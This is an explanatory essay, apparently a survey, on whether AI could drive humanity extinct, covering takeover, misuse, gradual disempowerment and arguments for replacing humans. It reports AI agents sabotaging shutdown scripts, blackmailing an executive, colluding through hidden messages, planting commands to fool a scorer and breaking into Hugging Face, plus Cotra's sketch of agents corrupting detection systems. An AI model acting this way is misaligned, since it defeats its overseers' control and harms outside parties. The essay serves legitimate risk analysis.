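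An AI might spare us at first because it would need people to run mines, power stations and chip factories, and killing them would cut off its own electricity. That protection would last only until robots could do the work. Partly successful training might also protect us. Carlsmith suggests that developers could remove a system's tendency to harm people directly while leaving it inclined to seek power in other ways. Such a system might take over without killing large numbers of people.

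An AI that could expand into space might also give up very little by sparing us, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune is about $77, and that Arnault, one of the world's richest people, will not send a stranger $77 merely because he would never miss it. This reply holds for an AI that is wholly indifferent to us, but one that cared about people even slightly might leave us our share of sunlight. Nobody knows whether training would leave an AI with that much concern.

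An AI might also keep a few thousand people alive for study or as insurance. That would prevent extinction in the strict sense, although nearly everyone would be dead.

Carlsmith's report does not estimate how likely a takeover would be to kill everyone, so the fractions used here are invented. If everyone died in half of all takeovers, the 5.4 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment in the table would mean a 2.7 per cent chance of extinction. If everyone died in one takeover in ten, the chance of extinction would be about 0.5 per cent.

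### "If anyone builds it"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think superintelligence would almost certainly cause human extinction. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which they argue that the major AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. The institute was already publicly pessimistic. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that in April 2022 one of its founders announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke.

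The book's main evidence about AI goals is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce similar surprises in AI. An AI would not need healthy people to achieve most of the strange goals that might result. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how the machines would win, but a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can safely predict the result without being able to predict the moves.

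Yudkowsky and Soares also think engineers would get only one attempt at superintelligence, because a failure would leave nobody alive to correct the mistake. They therefore want an international ban on building it, backed by force as a last resort.

Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares's book is full of premises they do not fully explain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, write that a book with such a title should contain plenty of evidence but does not. They have a stake in the dispute because they are defending their own AI work against people who say it will destroy the world. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their conclusion in the definition of intelligence.

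Carlsmith avoids that last charge by using "intelligence" only for abilities such as planning, learning and remembering. If the word meant the ability to achieve any goal, a superintelligence would defeat us by definition, and the charge would be serious. With his narrower definition, he has to argue separately that these abilities would bring power, and he treats this as a step that could fail.

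The analogy with evolution is also weaker than it looks, because nobody examined human brains or corrected their faults before the species spread, while developers can test an AI system and retrain it. But these tests measure behaviour, which is poor evidence about a system that behaves well because it has recognised a test. The dispute depends on whether lessons from weaker systems would still apply to much stronger ones. If they would, engineers can learn from many attempts before they build a dangerous system. The book gives good reasons to take the danger seriously, but it does not show that disaster is nearly certain.

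### Could an AI actually do it?

Even an AI that aimed to kill everyone would need a way to reach people who live far apart. Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined this problem in a 2025 study led by Michael Vermeer, who describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and scattered. They then looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change.

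They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few to hit everyone or to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the smoke would block less sunlight than the debris from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles.

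The team could not rule out the other two possibilities, deliberately engineered disease and the secret mass production of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A disease would still have to reach communities that shut themselves off. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. To leave fewer than 4,000 people, the pathogen would have to kill more than 99.99995 per cent.

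RAND's team decided that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people, because it would still have to deal with survivors after society collapsed.

Keeping itself running without people is the hardest requirement for an AI to meet with present technology, because an AI that destroyed the electricity grid would soon stop working too. People could also watch for progress towards this ability, since a fully automated economy would be hard to hide.

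The first requirement, that a system must have extinction as an objective, looks too strict. Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear machines that kill us as a side effect. In the waste heat example, the machines only need to keep expanding while people are unable to stop them. The study also covers only three means of extinction, and a much more intelligent system might find others. Nobody can test that possibility in advance, so it is a reason for caution about RAND's conclusion rather than evidence against it.

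### Layers of protection, and people who want to cause harm

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines the barriers between a dangerous AI and human extinction. Developers might train the system badly, but tests could reveal the fault. If the tests miss it, limits on what the system can reach could still contain the system. Governments could forbid its use, operators could interrupt it, and survivors could recover from a disaster that none of these measures had stopped. Evidence that one barrier has failed does not show that the others would fail too.

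They insist that extinction needs an argument of its own. It is not enough to show that AI could wreck the economy or kill billions, because the species continues as long as some people survive and can have children. For extinction alone, their accounting comes to

P(extinction) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(extinction without C)

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. If the chance of catastrophe were 10 per cent and the chance of surviving it were 99 per cent, both invented figures, the first term would be 0.1 per cent. The second term is the chance of extinction without such a catastrophe, which might happen if humans slowly lost influence. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these quantities.

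They also warn against treating the barriers as independent. If each of the six fails one time in ten and the failures are unrelated, all six fail together one time in a million. But a 1 per cent chance that a single cause defeats all six raises the risk to at least 1 per cent, which is ten thousand times higher. Such a cause might be a flawed AI model that the company used to test its new systems, monitor them and plan the emergency response.

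Some of the barriers do not help when someone uses a properly working AI to cause harm. Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse can begin with a system that follows its instructions exactly. Misuse would also meet RAND's first requirement, because a human could supply the objective. In 2023 an anonymous user told ChaosGPT, an agent built on an OpenAI model, to destroy humanity. It searched the web, posted some threats on Twitter and achieved nothing. It was harmless because it was weak, and the same instruction could be much more dangerous if given to a capable system.

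Persson and Savulescu feared that cleverer people would be better able to destroy the world. AI could have the same effect much sooner, because an ordinary person could use its abilities without waiting for a genetically enhanced child to grow up. Companies can make their systems refuse requests for help with an attack and can report the people who make them, but those controls are much harder to enforce on a model that anyone can download and modify. Misuse may therefore be the easiest way for AI to contribute to a terrible disaster, but a single attack would be unlikely to kill everyone, because a human attacker would still face the difficulty RAND identified of reaching remote and isolated survivors.

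### What AI agents have done so far

The argument about power-seeking AI had no real behaviour to draw on until 2025. That year Palisade Research, an American research group, reported that some OpenAI models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. Anthropic placed models from several companies in a fictional firm that planned to replace them, and many blackmailed an executive to prevent it. In a still more artificial version, many cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. The researchers had built these situations to leave the models few other options, so the results show what the models could do under pressure but are weak evidence of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

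An incident in July 2026 was not staged. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof, without contacting the others. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into that way. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

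The agents had already worked out the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never set up the check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting their answers.

The incident supports several steps in the argument. OpenAI wanted its agents to solve the tasks, but they pursued a passing score instead. To get it, they sought information, access and allies, much as instrumental convergence predicts. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. About 7 per cent of the records it examined contained disguised commands, which the agents had tested as a way to fool the scorer. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious, according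 to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a forum page about the report.

The evidence on self-preservation is mixed. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, and several crashed as a result. This is consistent with the theory, since an agent has no reason to keep itself running if others will keep pursuing the same goal. But it also means the agents did not show a drive to survive for its own sake.

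The agents in the report were trying to earn marks on a test and to deceive a program, not their human supervisors. Nothing in the report shows that they aimed to rule anyone, let alone kill them, and they could not have kept their own computers running without people. The investigation did not cover whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced it. METR also had to use AI agents to read most of the records, and those agents ran on one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found no sign that the agents reading the records had lied, but could not rule it out.

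Finding the cause would require much more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants investigators to be able to do, including run the models involved, search their training data and interview staff. Researchers could also retrain a model without certain material to see whether the behaviour goes away.

One of the investigators reached a much more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra (2026) writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within another six months. That operation could recruit newer models, corrupt the systems meant to detect it and gradually gain control of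 the company. By then, governments and armies might depend so heavily on AI that it could seize power from them too.

Cotra's route is coherent, but the July agents did not come close to most of its steps. The phrase "more than 50% of the way" compares how serious two incidents were and is not a probability. Nobody knows how hard the later steps would be. One reader of her essay asked why OpenAI had not run the test on computers with no internet connection. This would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it could not be done for agents whose ordinary work is online.

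### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, rejects the idea that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 essay that humans have that wish because they evolved as social animals competing for survival and status. They argued that machines, which did not evolve this way, would have the wish only if somebody built it in.

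This argument is a good answer to films about vengeful robots, but instrumental convergence does not require an instinct to compete for mates or status. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into the company's computers because it seemed useful for passing a test, not because they had such an instinct. LeCun is right that usefulness alone does not guarantee a grab for power, since a system with narrow goals and close supervision may gain nothing from one.

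LeCun also argues that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents, will never reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, the danger may be further away than many people think. But he expects other designs to reach it and is working on them, so the disagreement is mainly about timing and method.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They also argue that even a brilliant system has little power to do damage unless people connect it to something important, and that people will normally want to see it work reliably in minor jobs first. In their view, a machine with such poor judgment that it would turn the world into paperclips would fail at ordinary tasks long before anyone put it in charge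 of a factory. To limit the remaining risk, they recommend familiar precautions such as narrow permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which do not require the machine to have perfect goals.

The paperclip reply works against a machine that misunderstands its instructions. It is weaker against one that understands them well but pursues something else, because such a machine could perform reliably until it had the access it needed. In July 2026 the agents started from a test that was supposed to be isolated and took access that nobody had given them, without anyone having to trust them with an important job.

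Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a security failure that better isolation would have stopped, which supports their choice of remedy. But the failure also weakens their forecast, which depends on organisations taking such precautions. One of the world's leading AI companies had failed to isolate agents it was testing for their ability to break into computers.

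## Could humans die out without being attacked, once AI no longer needs them?

People could lose control of the world without any AI attacking them. A company might replace its staff because machines cost less, a government might let AI draft its laws because the drafts were better, and voters might approve of both. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this process gradual disempowerment in 2025. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) describes it as a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI overtakes human experts in one field after another.

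The theory does not depend on misaligned AI. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argues that competition could push people out of power even if every AI faithfully followed its operators' goals. AI need not end up in charge either. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose it through disruption alone. If hundreds of AI systems ran the world's food supply, each for a different company, and no person could repair the whole when it failed, people would have lost control of their food without any AI gaining it.

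### Why institutions have served people

Governments have usually needed their people's work, taxes and military service. A ruler who let his peasants starve also lost his harvest and his army. Workers could win higher pay by striking because the factory stopped without them, and some dictators fell when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. AI would make rulers and employers less dependent on people. If machines did the work, the state could live on taxes from the companies that ran them, strikes would not stop production, and the government could use armed robots against a crowd.

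Culture has depended on people because ideas could spread only from one person to another. Ideas that harm their believers therefore tend to disappear. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, forbade sex and so could grow only by recruiting, and they have shrunk from several thousand members to a handful. But AI systems could write, recommend and pass on harmful ideas indefinitely, even as the people who held them died out.

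Oil states partly test the political argument. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, notes that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' work, and argues that such states have little incentive to look after their people. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on hospitals, schools and public jobs, though neither lets voters choose its ruler. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was already one when it found the oil. The comparison gives more reason to fear that people would lose political power than that they would die out.

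If people lost influence in one area, they could lose it in others too. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how wealth funds political campaigns, political decisions determine which industries make money, and culture shapes what people buy and how they vote. If a country's richest companies employed almost nobody, they might lobby against the laws that protected the remaining workers, then replace those workers too.

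*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts in culture, because the values people use to govern everything else come from it. It cites social media algorithms, which it says have already radicalised politics and shifted election results. The evidence for that is mixed. When researchers altered what Facebook and Instagram users saw for three months around the 2020 American election, the users' political attitudes hardly changed.

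People may begin to lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that unaided workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. An editor who approves whatever the AI drafts might publish ten articles while a careful colleague finishes one. If readers don't mind, the first editor keeps the job, although the articles may no longer express what either editor thinks.

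### Powerless but alive

Humans could lose power, whether gradually or in a takeover, without anyone being killed. The loss need not be permanent either. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who hand decisions to machines can recover their influence as long as they can still replace the machines or change the arrangement. Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, but by "doom" he means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which some people could survive.

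Without an attack, extinction would need a further cause, and the two most plausible are that people can no longer afford to live or that they have too few children.

### What happened to the horses

Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, recall that in 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. For most of the nineteenth century, new machines did not reduce the demand for horses. Railways took over long journeys, but horses still hauled goods to and from the stations. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains that inventions such as the canal made each horse more productive, and that horses that lost one kind of work found another. The internal combustion engine, however, could replace horses at almost everything. As late as 1915, a tractor sales booklet still included the assurance that some horses would always have to be kept.

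The table combines several counts. Albrecht's *You are not a horse* gives the totals for 1840 and 1920 and the figure for 1960, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee give the total for 1900. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports the farm census figures for 1920 and 1954, and Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* gives the one for 2002.

| Year | American horses and mules | What the count covers |
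|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 million | The whole country |
| 1900 | More than 21 million | The whole country |
| 1920 | 27.3 million | The whole country |
| 1920 | More than 25 million | Farms only |
| 1954 | 4.1 million | Farms only |
| 1960 | About 3 million | Farms only |
| 2002 | 3.7 million | Farms only, including donkeys |

On farms, the number fell by about 84 per cent in 34 years, while the number of tractors rose from 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million. By 1960 the fall had reached about 88 per cent, matching the figure in a text carried by the Philadelphia Fed. The remaining horses also had less to do. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a 1950s government report by Csorba, found that farmers were using each horse-drawn machine less than before.

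The number of horses fell although nobody wanted to exterminate them. An essay published by the World Economic Forum (2015) explains that an extra horse was no longer worth its feed and care. Farmers therefore bred fewer horses and sold many for slaughter, and they could put the land that had grown horse feed to other uses.

The comparison with horses fails in several ways. Owners decided whether horses bred and when they died, while most people decide for themselves whether to have children. Albrecht points out that horses basically had one job, whereas people have thousands. Horses also could not own land, strike or vote. Afflictor's *It's Not Unreasonable To Expect People To Vote For Policies* quotes Brynjolfsson and McAfee's hope that people will use their votes to avoid the horses' economic fate. Nor did horses die out. Their numbers on farms rose by 19.3 per cent between 1997 and 2002,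 long after tractors had taken over their work, because people like horses. Horses did lose most of their economic value within a few decades, but that is weak evidence that humans would disappear.

### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how AI could take over paid work until people cannot afford basic needs. The standard economic objection is comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because it frees her time for legal work. Likewise, even if machines did everything better than people, they could gain by leaving some tasks to humans. Tabarrok had argued elsewhere that advanced AI would not make human labour worthless, and reports in *What About The Horses?* (2025) that readers kept replying that horses must have had a comparative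 advantage too.

The readers had a point, because comparative advantage guarantees that some work is worth trading, but not that it pays enough to live on. If anyone can build more machines, no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work:

w ≤ c × h / a

Here w is the hourly wage, c is the cost of running a machine for an hour, h is what a person produces in that hour and a is what the machine produces. Suppose a machine costs $1 an hour and works five times as fast as a person. Then the wage cannot exceed 20 cents an hour, or $2 for a ten-hour day. If food and shelter cost $4 a day, people could all have jobs and still starve. The lawyer's secretary earns more than this because the lawyer cannot make copies of herself.

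Wages could stay higher if technology also made people more productive. In a toy model in the comments on *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, everyone stays employed above subsistence indefinitely if human productivity grows fast enough relative to full automation. If human productivity rises by 1 or 2 per cent a year and automation by 10 per cent or more, human labour eventually becomes obsolete in the model. Some customers might always pay extra for a human nurse or priest, but those customers would need an income.

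AI could make food cheaper, but it could also raise the price of farmland. A hectare of solar panels in a sunny place can produce 500 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth $20,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour. A hectare of wheat that yields 3.5 tonnes brings in less than $800 at $220 a tonne. These are rough revenue figures that leave out costs, but they show how easily someone who wanted land for solar power could outbid someone who wanted it for wheat. Most farmland is still farmed because demand for electricity is limited, and a machine economy that kept growing could remove that limit.

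Even then, people who grew their own food on their own land could survive whatever happened to wages and prices. The world uses about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, so 40,000 people would need about 8,000 hectares, a square with sides of about nine kilometres. The economic route ends in extinction only if people cannot keep even that much land.

### Could people live on property or taxes?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought in which machines may replace nearly all workers, but people remain in the economy as owners and consumers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this objection to Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that people would earn no wages, but some would still receive a large income from capital they own. These owners might be only a small fraction of humanity, which could be dreadful for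 everyone else but would prevent extinction.

One reply is that ordinary savers may find it hard to buy shares in the fastest-growing parts of the economy. A more serious one is that the safety of property depends on the state that protects it. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that debates about the economics of AI often leave key assumptions unstated, and the safety of property is an important one. Owners who did no work would be using resources that an AI-run state could use for something else. Idle landowners kept their estates for centuries in much of Europe, but the officials and soldiers who protected them were human, and many hoped to own land themselves.

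Taxes could support people who owned nothing. Paying 8 billion people $5,000 a year would cost $40 trillion, more than a third of the world's present output. If the economy grew to 100 times its present size, a tax of less than 0.5 per cent of output would cover it. *Position* therefore recommends introducing a tax on AI before governments lose their incentive to help citizens.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) examines an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who expect labour's share of income to fall to zero. They think a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The tax would need international agreement because companies could move to a country without it. But one country that kept its tax and fed its people would be enough for humans to survive, provided the others left it alone.

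### How fast could falling births end the species?

A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. At 1.4, close to the present level in the European Union, each generation is two-thirds the size of the last. If the whole world stayed at that level, a population of 8 billion would shrink to

8 billion × (2/3)^30 ≈ 42,000

after 30 generations, or 900 years if parents are 30 on average when their children are born. It would fall below 40,000 in the next generation. That is a cautious figure for the minimum viable population, the smallest number of people from which the species could recover, since RAND's team thought a few thousand might be enough. With no recovery, the last person would disappear after about 57 generations, or 1,700 years.

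| Children per woman, worldwide | Size of each generation relative to the last | Time for 8 billion to fall to 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 90% | About 3,700 years |
| 1.4 | 67% | About 900 years |
| 1.0 | 48% | About 490 years |
| 0.7 | 33% | About 330 years |

South Korea has already been close to the bottom row, but the world still averages slightly more than two children per woman.

AI might reduce births by giving people companions they prefer to a partner or a child. Jedlička expects AI to enter care, intimacy and upbringing unless governments severely restrict it, and thinks this could change the norms of family life, though he expects some people to resist. He describes social mechanisms but does not measure any effect on births. South Korea's fertility rate fell below one child per woman in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, so births can fall a long way without AI companions.

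The effect would have to be large to change the timescale much. If companions led one in ten would-be parents to have no children, the birth rate would fall from 1.4 to 1.26 children per woman, and the population would take about 720 years to fall to 40,000 instead of 900. AI could also raise births if it took over housework, looked after babies at night or freed parents from long hours at work.

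The main weakness of this route is that some groups have far more children than others. Suppose 99 per cent of people follow the two-thirds pattern, while the other 1 per cent, or 80 million, grow by a fifth in each generation. The growing group becomes the majority after eight generations. The world's population falls to a low of about 620 million after 270 years and passes 8 billion again about 780 years from the start.

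This recovery depends on enough of the group's children staying in it. If the group would otherwise grow by a fifth each generation, it can lose up to a sixth of each generation to the wider culture without shrinking. If it loses a quarter, it shrinks by a tenth per generation and falls below 40,000 after about 2,200 years. Quebec's Catholics had some of the largest families in the rich world until the mid-twentieth century, but within a generation their birth rate had fallen below replacement. The Amish of North America have large families and keep most of their children in the church, partly by limiting the technology they use.

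Only one such community has to last for humanity to survive. But the Amish also need farmland, so the two routes could combine. A group that resisted AI companions and kept having children could still die out if machines took over its land.

### An AI that thinks nobody should be born

Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a benevolent superintelligence that knows more about ethics than we do. It studies conscious life on Earth and finds that the bad almost always outweighs the good in the lives of biological creatures. People fail to notice this because evolution gave them an "existence bias", a drive to go on living no matter what. The AI also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing, and concludes that it would be best if no more people were born.

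Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, and its supporters do not generally want to kill anyone. Humanity would end peacefully once people stopped having children. Metzinger calls this a thought experiment, not a prediction, and does not assign it a probability.

He admits that the claim about suffering might be false, or that AI might make it false by changing our brains so that life became worth living. It is also hard to see what people could say to disprove the claim, because if they say they enjoy their lives, the AI can dismiss this as existence bias.

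Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, objects that an AI cannot simply discover the right ethics, because its makers first have to decide what they mean by "ethics". If it learns people's values from what they choose, it will never conclude that they are wrong to want to live. If it works out what they would want after better information and more reflection, the answer depends on how it resolves the inconsistencies in their values. An AI could therefore reach Metzinger's conclusion only if its makers had allowed for a result that most people would reject. This is a good answer to the idea that greater intelligence alone leads to anti-natalism, but it is less reassuring about accidents, since developers cannot yet specify an AI's values precisely.

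Persuasion would also have to work on almost everyone, since even a small group that refused could continue the species. Metzinger himself predicts that humans would immediately declare war on such an AI. If the AI secretly sterilised people instead of persuading them, that would be an attack even though it killed nobody. The last person might die about 120 years later, unless doctors restored fertility first.

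### Would there be time to change course?

If the population shrank over nine hundred years, people would have a long time to notice. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including the feedback that worsens disempowerment but leaving out the feedback that could slow it, such as resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička grants that the early revolts often had little lasting effect, but notes that AI now threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

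Supporters of the theory can reply that slow problems seldom get urgent attention. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a scenario in which governments keep responding to visible emergencies while people's role in the economy gradually shrinks. Attention may not be enough to solve slow problems, either. South Korea has spent more than $200 billion trying to raise its birth rate, which remains among the lowest in the world.

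The economic route might also be much faster. If human numbers fell as fast as farm horse numbers did between 1920 and 1954, 8 billion people would become 40,000 in about 230 years. A fall that steep would require many early deaths as well as few births, so people would know that smaller families weren't the only cause. Their ability to stop it would depend on how much power they still had. A country that still controlled its land, courts and army could reserve farmland for its people at any point during the decline. If AI already controlled all three, people would have to persuade it to let them keep the land.

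## Would it be bad if better successors replaced us?

Several well-known computer scientists and philosophers would accept or even welcome the end of *Homo sapiens* if better beings took its place, though almost nobody hopes for an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. These thinkers deny that this kind of extinction would be a catastrophe, so telling them that extinction is a catastrophe won't persuade them.

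### Who is in favour?

Hans Moravec predicted that machines would replace us and offered ideas on how "to help the process along" in a 1989 article quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. He called the machines "the children of our minds". He did not call for killing anyone, and in his later book *Robot* he imagined people living in comfortable retirement, paid for by taxes on robot-run companies.

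Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, has said that the "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it, even though the machines may "displace us from existence". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports a Wall Street Journal interview in which he was more cautious. Sutton compared AI to a child, whom no parent would want to fit with an off switch. If humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". His acceptance was conditional, and so falls well short of the secret hope described in the headline.

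Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, wants AI to produce a "worthy successor" to humankind. He told the same newspaper that moral value will not always reside only in humans. Because he wants the successor to be worthy, he also has reason to oppose one that nobody has checked.

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes the most explicit case, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we would have to sacrifice comparatively little. He expects that we will be able to build artificial creatures with whatever traits we choose, and concludes that "we should engineer our extinction" so that the planet's resources can go to creatures with better lives. A massacre would not be a small sacrifice, so his argument supports having no more children, but it does not support killing anyone. Sutton's and Faggella's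 remarks do not call for killing either, but they leave open what should happen to people who refuse to be replaced.

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible, has given conflicting answers. In one issue of its newsletter, the movement denies wanting to get rid of humans and calls human flourishing a core value. In another, it describes itself as not "human-centric" and counts any flourishing consciousness as good.

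It is hard to tell how many people in the industry hold such views. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told the Wall Street Journal that the number who think people should get out of the way "is small", but that they hold very influential positions. This is one insider's impression, and surveys of the public don't show how many AI researchers would mind if AI ended the human race. In a 2023 survey, 55 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

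In November, Mills (2026) reported a related dispute in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, her unnamed sources said that some Anthropic employees associated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believe humans will and should safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he thinks so. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* carries a fuller text, in which he adds that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, had also rejected any "handover"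 of society.

This dispute is about who should make decisions. Someone could want AI to govern because it might keep people alive and well for longer, so the reports are poor evidence of support for replacing humanity.

### From kindness to self-extinction

Rueda asks whether the wish to do good could oblige humanity to die out. His argument has five main steps:

1. We ought to benefit others, and a genetic change that makes people healthier, cleverer or happier usually benefits them.
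2. People who are going to have a child should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Julian Savulescu calls this the Principle of Procreative Beneficence.
3. Most people want humanity to have descendants. Humanity therefore has a similar duty on a larger scale, just as it has a collective duty to deal with climate change.
4. Posthuman lives could be much better than ours, because posthumans would have far more of what we already value, such as health and intelligence.
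5. Nobody enjoys these benefits unless posthumans come to exist, so humanity should steer enhancement towards creating them.

Rueda calls this conclusion the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity. It becomes a duty of self-extinction if we also assume that welfare matters equally whoever has it. Suppose each posthuman life contains twice as much welfare as a human one. Five billion posthumans would then have more total welfare than 8 billion humans. If humans had to die out to make that possible, an impartial person would have to accept it. Dying out would be a moral obligation rather than an act of unusual generosity.

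A critic could say that posthumans have no interests for us to serve because they do not exist yet. Rueda agrees that this objection defeats the principle for anyone who thinks morality is about satisfying existing preferences. He instead bases the principle on classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness, and cites the philosopher R. M. Hare's view that possible happy people have an interest in existing. Many philosophers reject that view because someone who never exists cannot miss out on life.

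The third step also requires more than Savulescu's principle does. A couple who choose the healthiest of their own embryos still have their own child. Replacing humanity with AI would be more like having them raise a stranger's embryo instead because that child would probably be happier, and few people think the couple must do that.

The last step depends on scarcity. If the Earth has room for only 8 billion beings of either kind, replacing a human with a posthuman always adds to total welfare, so maximising welfare means replacing every human. If there is room for both, 8 billion humans and 5 billion posthumans have more welfare between them than the posthumans alone, so by the same reasoning the humans should stay. Shiller's conclusion mentions the planet's resources for this reason. Successors who could live in space would need very little of what we use, although a strict maximiser would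 still want those resources to go to them.

### Why Rueda rejects his own principle

Rueda thinks the principle fails, partly because of the harm replacement would cause. He argues that large parts of the population would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably live side by side, with new inequalities and perhaps violence. Supporters could answer that governments might reduce these harms, and that a world with some posthumans may still be better than a world with none. Rueda replies that partial replacement would not satisfy the principle, which aims to replace humanity completely. This reply is weak because the principle, as he words it, requires only that a more valuable posthuman existence be created, and a mixed world could meet that requirement without anyone going extinct.

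Rueda also thinks the programme would be unfair to earlier generations. People alive during the change would pay for it with money they could have spent on reducing poverty or climate change, and laboratory animals would suffer in the research. One reply is that the early generations would get some of the benefits themselves, and that posthuman lives might be so good, and last so long, that they would justify the expense. Rueda answers that posthumans may never arrive, since an asteroid or a nuclear war could end the programme halfway.

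Uncertainty alone does not settle this. If a programme were certain to take 1 unit of welfare from present people and had a 1 per cent chance of producing 1,000 units for posthumans, its expected benefit would be 10 units, ten times the loss. Rueda's point is much stronger as one about fairness, because real people would certainly lose welfare for the sake of beings who may never exist.

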